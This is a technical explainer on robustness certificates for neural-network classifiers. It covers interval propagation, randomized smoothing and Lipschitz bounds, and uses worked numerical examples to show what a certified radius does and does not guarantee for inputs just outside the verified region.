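# What a neural network robustness certificate implies for inputs just outside the verified region

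## What a certificate covers and what graceful degradation would mean

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proof that the network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated region. The standard case is an image classifier and a small ball around one test image. The predicted class stays the same however an attacker or a noisy sensor changes the image, as long as the result stays inside the ball. Some certificates replace the proof with a statement that holds with a stated high probability.

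Research on certificates began as a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from an ordinary input too slightly for a person to notice but still change the network's prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount how new attacks repeatedly broke defences built against earlier ones. A certificate rules out every attack within its region, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't rule out any attacks outside that region, and a network in use will meet inputs there. Engineers say a system degrades gracefully when it gets worse gradually as conditions leave its design range. Whether certified networks do so just outside the verified region depends on how one defines the region's edge and what counts as getting worse.

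### Scores, margins and balls

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), for an input x and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin at x is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is zero where two classes tie for the highest score, and those points make up the decision boundary.

Measuring the distance between inputs requires a norm. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each input value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single value. Image researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph contains every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ₂ ball limits the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make a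 few large changes or many small ones.

Local robustness at x with radius ε then means, in the form that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

A neural network verifier tries to prove such statements. Verifiers commonly compute a lower bound on the original class's lead over every rival class throughout the ball. If the bound is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier may find a counterexample or end without an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly models a verifier as a function that outputs 1, −1 or 0.

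### Certified radius and true radius

The true radius r* is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction. The certified radius R is the distance within which the prediction has been proved not to change. If the proof is correct, R is at most r*, but it can be much smaller.

Linear classifiers are a rare case where the certified radius can equal the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) gives the exact ℓ₂ radius as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4), b = −2.5 and x = (1, 0.5), the score is 2.5, the length of w is 5, and the radius is 0.5. If a cruder method proves only 0.3, inputs at distances 0.4 and 0.51 are both outside the verified region. The certificate doesn't distinguish between them, although all inputs at 0.4 keep their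 label and some at 0.51 get the other one.

Most methods for deep networks are of the cruder kind. Interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer, yields radii that Jin and colleagues call conservative, meaning they are correct but may be too small. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, yields approximate radii that are correct with a stated high probability.

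A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a violation, and a complete verifier, given enough time, certifies every region that has none. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. The field's annual competition scores these mistakes very differently. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

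Complete verification is NP-complete. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, adds that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a radius within any constant fraction of the radius a complete verifier could certify. So there is no general way to convert R to r*.

Often the gap exists because someone fixed ε in advance. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests small vision transformers at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, with 100 images per model and 100 seconds per image. Its designers removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example and images that a simple verifier could settle. A verified result on one of the remaining images shows that the prediction holds out to 1/255, but the benchmark doesn't test 2/255.

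The edge of the verified region is also exact. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample from the slightly enlarged region, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the original input limits with no tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is still allowed on outputs to account for rounding differences, but a counterexample that depends on it can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

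A certificate compares the network's prediction at x with its predictions nearby, not with the correct label. Cullen and colleagues stress that a misclassified input, or one that an attacker has already altered, can therefore have a certificate too. Their example is a classifier that assigns the same class to every input, so every point gets a certificate even though accuracy is poor. If x is misclassified, the first change of prediction beyond R may even be to the correct class.

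### Many small balls, or one region

Some certificates cover balls around a finite list of test inputs, while others cover a whole operating range with one or a few regions.

Competition benchmarks include both kinds of region. The image tasks use balls. The ACAS Xu networks, which are used for aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs, and the verifier has to prove a property over ranges of them. In another benchmark, a controller keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables, each ranging from −0.8 to 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. A person can tell what lies outside such a region, such as a larger heading error.

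Ten thousand balls cannot cover an input space of 3,072 pixel values. Ideally, researchers would verify a ball around every relevant input, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "relevant" has no formal description here, so they use a test set instead. A new photograph from the same camera will usually lie outside every verified ball, so an image classifier in use normally operates outside the verified region.

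Global robustness attempts to close the gaps. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between several runs of the network, whereas local robustness fixes one reference input. The simplest version would require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. No classifier that uses more than one label on a connected space can satisfy this, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Some definitions therefore let the network abstain near the boundary. Others, including the one in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), apply only where the network's confidence is high. Confidence-based global robustness is difficult to verify at scale. Before that paper's method, verifiers for it could handle only networks with tens of neurons, while local tools handled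 thousands.

### "Domain" in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The word "domain" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In verification research it can mean the small neighbourhood of one input, as it does in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural network robustness, defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". These attributes can include sentence length or the size of a face in a picture. The terms "declared domain", for the inputs on which a developer claims robustness, and "verified region", for the inputs that a proof covers, distinguish the two. Either may be larger.

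ISO lists four properties that formal methods can check, and notes that the list is not exhaustive:

- Stability is the extent to which the output remains the same as inputs vary over a domain. The question can be closed (is the variation under this threshold?) or open (what is the largest stable domain?). For a ball around one input, the open question asks for the true radius.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. It suits networks that predict a number, and the check is usually against a threshold.
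- Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output, so that an expert can judge whether a network recognises a car by its wheels or by something else.
- Reachability concerns a network that steers an agent step by step, and whether the agent can arrive at a given set of states, such as a collision.

Each of the four properties is relative to a stated set. A stability criterion must specify the domain on which it was measured, and a reachability criterion applies to a given set of initial states. According to the standard's general discussion of robustness, a local guarantee also does not extend to other samples in the dataset. The clauses that define the domain and these properties set no requirement for inputs outside the domain, such as a minimum performance or a rate of decline.

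ISO's sample description of a face-capture domain gives one example of graceful degradation. Detection works best with the camera level with the face, and gets worse once the viewing angle is more than 30 degrees above that level or 20 degrees below it. But this is a developer's remark about a system, and no proof supports it.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a companion document on statistical methods, separates in-domain robustness from out-of-domain robustness (ISO, 2025). Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, where background noise tests in-domain robustness and Austrian speakers test out-of-domain robustness. According to the draft's project record, voting had closed by 28 April 2026, but the draft was not yet a standard at that stage.

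### Three ways to be outside

An input can fall outside the verified region by being too far from a certified input. The perturbation is of the same type as those the certificate covers, but larger, such as an ℓ₂ distance of 0.6 when the proof only holds up to 0.5. "Just outside" has a clear meaning in this case, and most of the mathematics applies to it.

The norm can also be a poor measure of how different two inputs look. If a 32×32 colour image has a black left half and a white right half, moving the dividing line one pixel sideways is hard to see, but it changes 32 pixels by the full range in all three colour channels. The ℓ₂ distance is √96, or about 9.8, which is nearly twenty times a radius of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues name rotations and shifts as attacks that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover.

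Switching from one norm to another produces a milder version of the same trouble, and here one can do the sum. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r is a cube, and in d dimensions its corners lie at ℓ₂ distance r√d from the centre. The cube fits inside an ℓ₂ ball of radius R only if r is at most R/√d, which is the conversion that Cullen and colleagues derive for general norms. For images it is harsh:

| Image | Values (d) | ℓ∞ radius that an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 guarantees | ℓ₂ radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 |
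|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 4.6/255 | 0.11 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 0.22 |
| 64×64 colour | 12,288 | 1.2/255 | 0.43 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 1.52 |

On the largest images, an ℓ₂ certificate of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of a third of one brightness step, which is less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image. Changing every colour value by a single step takes the image far outside the verified region. In the other direction the radius carries over unchanged, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ₂ radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03. These are guaranteed minimums, and a particular network may do better. For the linear classifier above, the conversion gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.354, while the exact radius is 2.5/(3 + 4), or 0.357.

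Finally, the data can come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, another country's road signs, or speakers of Austrian German. A new input may then not be a perturbed copy of any certified input, so we learn little from its distance to a certified ball. The data can also shift when every individual input belongs to the intended domain. ISO's draft gives the example of a voice recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used on a group that is 80% men. Only the mixture of voices has changed, but the observed performance can change with it.

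### What could decline gradually

A label cannot degrade. It is "stop sign" or it is something else, so for one input and one label every failure is abrupt, and asking whether the failure is graceful leads nowhere. Three other quantities can change by degrees:

1. How far past the edge is the first error?
2. At a given distance, what share of inputs fails?
3. When the output is wrong, how wrong is it?

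The linear example shows how they differ. Its first error lies just beyond 0.5, so the cruder certificate of 0.3 leaves an error-free strip 0.2 wide, and the exact certificate leaves none. At distance 0.51, an attacker who chooses the direction can always change the label, but random noise of that size changes it only about 6.3% of the time, because only that share of the circle lies across the boundary. At distance 1 the share is 33%. The errors also grow in size, with the original class trailing by at most 0.05 at distance 0.51 and by up to 2.5 at distance 1.

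In the first question, the nearest change of prediction need not be an error, because a picture of a cat can be altered until it becomes a picture of a dog, and the label should then change. In the second, "share" can mean the fraction of points around one test image that fail, or the fraction of test images that have at least one failing point around them. The answer to the third depends on what the output is used for. A network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part can be wrong by an hour or by a year, and the size of the error matters. A classifier's margin can also be tracked, but a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit is just as wrong at a margin of 0.05 as at a larger one. A small margin helps only if another part of the system uses it, such as a rule that hands control to a person when the top two scores are close.

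ISO's draft contains measures that roughly correspond to all three questions: an estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes a decision, the percentage of test cases that fail, and the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions. Like average error, the drop in performance can combine how often errors occur with how large they are, so many small errors and a few large ones may produce the same figure.

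### Reading a certified accuracy curve

Papers on certified robustness usually plot certified accuracy against a radius r. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. The curve typically falls gradually as r grows, but this does not by itself show that the network degrades gracefully.

The slope of a certified accuracy curve shows how certified radii vary across images, not what happens to any one image beyond its own radius. Suppose ten test images have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, so the curve descends in ten even steps. Two networks with these radii would have the same curve even if one changed its label for every image just past that image's radius in all directions, while the other changed no labels until ten times that distance.

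The height of the curve at a given radius is the certified accuracy, which is a lower limit on the accuracy that would remain under attack, since some images without a proof are still robust. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack may exist. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes the two as underestimating and overestimating the true robustness. When the gap between them is wide, we can't tell how fast the true accuracy declines as the radius grows, even for the test set as a whole.

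With randomized smoothing, the shape of the certified accuracy curve depends partly on the computing budget. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate that no input can receive a radius above about 3.8σ at the usual setting of 100,000 noisy samples and a 0.1% chance of error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 0.5, every curve falls to zero by a radius of about 1.9. That drop reflects the number of samples, and the network may be stable on both sides of it.

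Reducing the curve to one number makes the problem worse. The average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero, equals the area under the curve, and a few very secure images can dominate it. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other classifies every input correctly, with 90% of the noisy votes each time. With 50 samples, the constant classifier scores higher, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples the accurate classifier scores higher, but with 200 or more the constant classifier does.

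## Why a proof about one region leaves the outside open

A certificate states that the margin is above zero for every input x in a region S. It implies nothing about inputs outside S, so neither a certificate nor a certified accuracy curve can show what happens to an image beyond its certified radius. Two networks can have identical certificates even if, at the same point outside S, the margin is positive for one and negative for the other.

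### Two functions that agree on [−1, 1]

Let the input be a single number, let S be the interval from −1 to 1, and take two possible margins:

m₁(x) = 1

m₂(x) = 1 − 1000·ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Inside S, x − 1 is never positive, so both margins equal 1 and a complete verifier certifies both. Outside S, m₁ stays at 1, but m₂ falls by 1 for every 0.001 that x rises above 1, so it is negative once x exceeds 1.001 and reaches −99 at x = 1.1. m₂ is simple enough for a network with one hidden neuron to compute.

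The same construction works for any ReLU network and any box. For a box with centre c and half-width ε, consider the sum over all inputs i of

ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ − ε) + ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ − ε).

This sum is zero inside the box and grows with distance outside it. Subtracting a large multiple of it from the winning class's score leaves the network's outputs on the box unchanged, so the certificate still holds, but the nearest error can then be arbitrarily close to the box. Adding a large enough multiple instead makes the prediction hold everywhere. Every certificate for a ReLU network on a box is therefore compatible both with errors arbitrarily close to the box and with no errors at all.

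A positive margin at the edge helps a little. These functions are continuous, so some strip beyond the edge must be free of errors. Its width depends on how steeply the margin falls. With a slope of 1000 the width is 0.001, and with a slope of a million it would be a millionth. Guaranteeing a useful width requires a limit on the slope outside the box (a Lipschitz constant), which the certificate does not provide.

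Nobody builds m₂ on purpose, and a trained network may well have similar slopes on both sides of the edge. But that is a guess about training, which a proof restricted to the box does not support.

### An interval proof and its edge

Interval bound propagation shows the same problem from the verifier's side. Take the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with the requirement that y is at least 0, and let both inputs range from −1 to 1. The verifier works through the network one step at a time:

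1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. Its ReLU lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output y lies between 0 and 2.

That proves the requirement. If both inputs instead range from −(1 + t) to 1 + t, the sum can reach 2 + 2t and the lower limit on y becomes −2t. The network produces that value when both inputs equal 1 + t. Every wider box therefore contains a violation, so the verified box is the largest box of this form on which the requirement holds.

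The violation is mild, though. At t = 0.1 the lowest output is −0.2, and the inputs with a negative output form a triangle at one corner that covers about 2.4% of the added strip. At (1.1, 0), the middle of the right-hand side, y is still 0.9.

A slightly different network gives the proof an edge where nothing goes wrong. Let

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

which is the same as 2 − |x₁ + x₂|. The lowest output on the original box is again 0. But interval propagation bounds the two ReLU terms separately. Each can reach 2, so the method arrives at a lower limit of −2, although the two terms can never be positive at the same time. It can prove the requirement only up to a half-width of 0.5, while the true limit is 1.

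Convex relaxation, a related method, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and tracks how the lines depend on the input. If s is x₁ + x₂ and ε is the half-width of the box, the upper lines for the two terms are (s + 2ε)/2 and (−s + 2ε)/2. Adding them cancels s and leaves 2ε, so the proof holds up to the true half-width of 1. Changing the verifier has doubled the certified radius of the same network. Cullen and colleagues say that convex relaxation usually gives tighter bounds, while interval propagation applies more generally.

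### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Interval methods have to follow the computation inside the network. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form, improving on two earlier proofs that yielded smaller radii. It works like this:

1. Take any classifier f, called the base classifier.
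2. Make many copies of the input x and add Gaussian noise to each, so that every pixel value changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ.
3. Let f classify every copy. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f returns most often.
4. Write pA for the winning class's share of the votes and pB for the runner-up's share.
5. The prediction of g then stays the same at every input closer to x, in ℓ₂ distance, than

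R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If several classes split the remaining votes and the runner-up gets only 0.05, R rises to 0.73.

The formula holds for any f, so it applies to networks too large for interval methods. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still builds on it for this reason.

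The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Even well inside the ball, f may change its label, as long as the certified label still wins the vote. On a 32×32 colour image with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has an ℓ₂ length of about 28, so the votes behind a certified radius of 0.64 come from images about 28 away. A smoothing certificate therefore depends on how f behaves far outside the ball, whereas an interval proof for a box depends only on how the network behaves inside the box.

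### Sampling moves the edge

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to count that class's votes. It then uses the count to compute a lower confidence limit, a number that the true pA exceeds with at least 99.9% probability. It uses this limit in place of pA and assumes that all other votes go to a single rival class, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

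Each run therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of such mistakes is at most ten. The 0.1% limits the chance of an unlucky draw of noise, not the proportion of points inside a ball that fail, and when the draw is good, every point in the ball is safe.

The number of samples also affects R. Suppose exactly 90% of the sampled votes go to the winner and σ is 0.5. With 1,000 samples the certified radius is about 0.56, and with 100,000 it is 0.63. If someone knew that the true share was 0.9, it would be 0.64. For the same network and image, an input at distance 0.6 is therefore outside the verified region with 1,000 samples but inside it with 100,000.

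Sampling still accounts for much of the method's computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the large number of samples as one of the method's two key limitations. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a one-time calibration to convert those predictions into radii with a high-probability guarantee.

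### Why the votes alone cannot prove more

Could a better formula get a larger radius from the same vote shares? Cohen and colleagues prove that it could not. According to their Theorem 2, for any perturbation longer than R there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its prediction under that perturbation. (The theorem assumes that pA and pB add up to at most 1.)

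The argument is simplest with two classes. Adding a fixed perturbation of length d to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which makes some images more likely to appear in it and others less likely. The ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of the shift, and it increases steadily with that distance. With pA = 0.9, the base classifier gives the wrong answer on 10% of the original cloud. The shift raises the error rate most if that 10% lies where the ratio is highest, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, makes this rigorous.

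Given the vote share, 10% of the noise must fall beyond that boundary, so it lies σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from x. After a shift of length d straight towards the boundary, the centre of the cloud is 0.64 − d from it. At d = 0.64 the centre reaches the boundary, half of the noisy copies fall on each side, and the vote is tied. R is therefore the distance from x to the decision boundary of the worst base classifier that could have produced these votes.

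Theorem 2 shows that for each perturbation beyond R, some base classifier fails. That classifier depends on the perturbation and need not be the one that was actually trained, so the theorem doesn't show that errors begin just outside R.

### A real edge and an apparent one

The worst case that the certificate allows for actually occurs with linear classifiers. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves all its predictions unchanged, and that R equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. At every distance greater than R, some perturbation of that length changes the prediction. For the linear classifier in the previous section, with w = (3, 4) and a boundary 0.5 away from x, the predicted class wins 84.1% of the votes when σ is 0.5 and 97.7% when σ is 0.25. The formula gives a radius of 0.5 in both cases.

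Their Proposition 6 covers the opposite extreme. The input is again a single number, and σ is 1. The base classifier outputs class −1 between −0.668 and 0.668 and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, 50.4% of the noisy copies land outside the middle interval, so the smoothed classifier g outputs class 1 with a certified radius of 0.01. That percentage is lowest at x = 0 and rises to 68% at x = 1 and 99% at x = 3. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs class 1 for every input, and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that one can choose the middle interval to make the certified radius as small as one likes while the prediction still never changes.

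The constant classifier of Cullen and colleagues is a less contrived case. It returns one class with probability 0.75 at every input, so with σ = 0.5 its certified radius is always 0.34, yet no perturbation of any size changes its smoothed prediction.

The edge of a certificate may therefore mark a real decision boundary or only the limit of what someone measured, and the measurement alone isn't enough to tell which. A linear classifier whose boundary lies 0.01 from the input wins 50.4% of the votes at σ = 1, the same share as the classifier in Proposition 6. Both get the same certificate, although the smoothed linear classifier fails at a distance of 0.011 and the smoothed classifier from Proposition 6 never fails.

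*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures how far a certificate computed from noisy samples falls short of a perfect certificate, which is computed with full knowledge of the smoothed classifier. Experiments are needed to find how large this shortfall is for trained networks, and attacks on smoothed classifiers provide some of the evidence.

### What the votes still guarantee beyond R

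The guarantee about the label ends at R, but the calculation that produced it works at any distance. For an input at distance d from x, the original class keeps a share of the votes of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, this guaranteed share is 0.45 at a distance of 0.7 and 0.24 at 1.0. Nothing special happens to it at R = 0.64, where it merely passes through one half. The noise level determines how fast it falls. Here are three combinations of σ and pA that give the same certified radius:

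| Distance from x | σ = 0.25, pA = 0.995 | σ = 0.5, pA = 0.90 | σ = 1, pA = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.64 (R) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Three equal certified radii thus come with quite different guarantees at distance 1. Heavier noise slows the decline but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% at these three noise levels, even without an attack.

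This guarantee is consistent with the rule that a proof about one region leaves the outside open, because it also draws on a second fact that holds everywhere. By construction, g averages over noise, so the transformed vote share Φ⁻¹(pA) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance at any input. This Lipschitz bound rules out sudden drops like that of m₂.

A guaranteed share below one half may look useless, since the original class can then lose. It does limit how decisively it can lose. At distance 0.7 no rival can have more than 55% of the votes, and at distance 1.0 no more than 76%. Suppose a system acts only when the winning class has at least 80% of the votes, and hands the decision to a person otherwise. A rival can reach 80% only if the original class falls to 20%, which is impossible at distances below

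σ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + Φ⁻¹(0.8)) = 1.06.

The label is therefore guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.64, and the system can't act on a changed label within 1.06. In exchange, the system may hand over decisions from a distance of 0.22 onwards, where the guaranteed vote share drops below 80%. These figures assume exact vote shares, and estimating the shares by sampling would shrink the guaranteed distances somewhat.

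The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues already contains such a rule: it takes a fresh sample of votes and abstains unless the lead is statistically clear. With 100 votes, two classes and an error rate of 0.1%, a label needs 67 votes to win. In the running example, with the worst possible base classifier, the procedure would return the rival label about 1% of the time at distance 0.7 and abstain in nearly all other runs. At distance 1.0, it would return the rival label about 99% of the time. With 10,000 votes, a label needs a little under 52% to win, and the procedure would return the rival label almost every time at 0.7. More votes therefore narrow the zone on both sides of the edge where the classifier abstains.

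Abstention has its own drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force the procedure to abstain inside the verified region by using a perturbation slightly smaller than R to push the vote close to a tie. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 votes were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway.

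The gradual decline in the guaranteed share is a property of Gaussian noise, not of smoothing in general. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) works out the guaranteed share for other kinds of noise, including uniform noise, which changes every value by a random amount between −γ and γ. Distance is then naturally measured by the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With γ = 0.8 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is again 0.64, but the guaranteed share falls in a straight line, to 0.46 at distance 0.7, 0.28 at 1.0 and zero at 1.44. Uniform noise never changes a value by more than γ, so the clouds around two distant inputs overlap very little. Beyond 1.44, every vote for the original class could have come from the part that the clouds don't share.

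### Enlarging R with more information

Theorem 2 rules out a larger certified radius only when nothing is known about the base classifier except the vote shares, so several groups have collected more information about it.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient of the vote share, which measures how fast the share changes as x moves. The worst case behind Theorem 2 has the steepest possible gradient. If the measured gradient is smaller, a single flat boundary can no longer explain the votes, and the new worst case has wrong answers on two opposite sides of x. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and a gradient of zero, the 10% of wrong votes splits into 5% on each side, and both boundaries lie farther from x. The paper's theorem then gives a radius of about 0.82 instead of 0.64.

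That is the most a gradient can add in this example. Levine and colleagues prove that their bound cannot be improved with the same information, and they present this as a negative result. A flat vote share shows only that the wrong answers balance, not that they lie scattered in all directions. Measuring the gradient also takes a lot of computation. On digit images shrunk to 7×7 pixels, significant gains appeared only at 10 million samples. A less demanding variant, which pairs each noisy copy with its mirror image on the other side of x, brought modest improvements on larger images.

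Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, studied the same kind of certificate and also found only marginal gains in the ℓ₂ radius. That radius depends only on the worst direction, but the gradient provides information about all directions. Their certified region therefore extends farthest in the direction in which the vote share rises, instead of forming a ball. As the gradient approaches its maximum, the region grows towards covering everything on one side of a flat boundary. Gains were therefore larger for perturbations confined to the red channel of an image. An input just outside the standard ball can be provably safe in most directions even when R has barely changed.

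One can also count votes under a second kind of noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, prove that for two classes a suitable second distribution recovers the true radius exactly. The ideal distribution covers precisely the inputs that the base classifier assigns to one class, so choosing it would require already knowing the decision region.

Their more practical result applies to a base classifier that makes no errors on some fixed fraction of the noise vectors, counted from the smallest up. If the number of input values d is large enough, the certified radius is at least 0.02σ√d. For a 224×224 colour image, this lower bound would be 7.8σ, about twice the limit that 100,000 samples impose on the standard method. The result requires exact vote shares and noise of a slightly different shape, and Li and colleagues find that sampling error quickly suppresses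 the radius's growth with d. Their certified radii were still consistently larger than the standard ones on three image datasets.

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2022), Cullen, Montague and colleagues used certificates at neighbouring points to enlarge the certified radius at an input x. If a neighbour's certified ball encloses the ball around x, the prediction at x holds out to the neighbour's radius minus the distance between the two points. They report larger radii for more than 80% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an average increase of 5%.

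Because Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, a neighbour's radius can't exceed R by more than the distance between the points. With exact vote shares, one enclosing ball therefore adds nothing. The gain has to come from combining several balls, from the fact that pixel values stop at 0 and 1, or from sampling error. Sampling error is a concern because each estimate on Tiny-ImageNet uses only 1,000 noisy copies and the search keeps the largest radius it finds, which makes a wrong certificate more likely than the stated failure probability.

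Restricting the type of base classifier also allows tighter certificates. Lee and colleagues obtain them for decision trees, because a tree cannot take the shape that the worst case requires.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a Gaussian-smoothed classifier's vote shares are so smooth that all their derivatives at a single input, taken together, determine them at every other input. In principle, someone who knew all the derivatives at x could compute exactly where the original class loses its majority, at any distance from x. In practice, even the first derivative is hard to get. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that approximating the full gradient by plain sampling would take 10 billion noisy copies for one 32×32 colour image, and nearly a trillion for one from ImageNet.

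## What a global Lipschitz bound implies outside the verified region

The margin m₂ in the previous section collapsed just past the edge because nothing limited its slope there. A global Lipschitz constant is exactly such a limit. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

For a classifier, f(x) is the list of class scores, and distances are ℓ₂ unless stated otherwise. The Lipschitz constant is global if the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs, and local if it holds only within a stated region. The margins m₁ and m₂ from the previous section have the same certificate on [−1, 1], but their global constants are 0 and 1000.

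### From a slope limit to a radius

For the ℓ₂ norm, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the certified radius from the inequality in a few steps. Let M be the margin at x.

1. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L·d.
2. The predicted class's lead over a rival is the difference between two scores. It shrinks fastest if one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, L·d/√2 each, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·d.
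3. This is true of every rival, so the margin at the new input is at least M − √2·L·d.
4. The prediction therefore cannot change within R = M/(√2·L).

With M = 0.85 and L = 2, the radius is 0.30.

The factor √2·L is valid for any two classes but larger than necessary when their last-layer weights are similar. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute a separate constant for each pair of classes. They multiply the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights. Suppose those weights are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their difference has length 0.63, while √2 times the norm of the whole last layer is 1.90, so the pairwise constant gives a radius three times as large from the same margin. Below, K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, however obtained,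 and R = M/K.

Randomized smoothing fits the same pattern. Each transformed vote share has a slope of at most 1/σ, so the difference between two of them has a slope of at most 2/σ. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show that dividing the winner's lead by 2/σ gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

### Past the radius

The inequality also holds beyond R. At a distance d > R from x, the original class may no longer lead, but it trails by at most K·(d − R). At 2R this bound equals M, the original class's lead at x, so no input closer to x than 2R can receive a wrong label with a margin larger than M.

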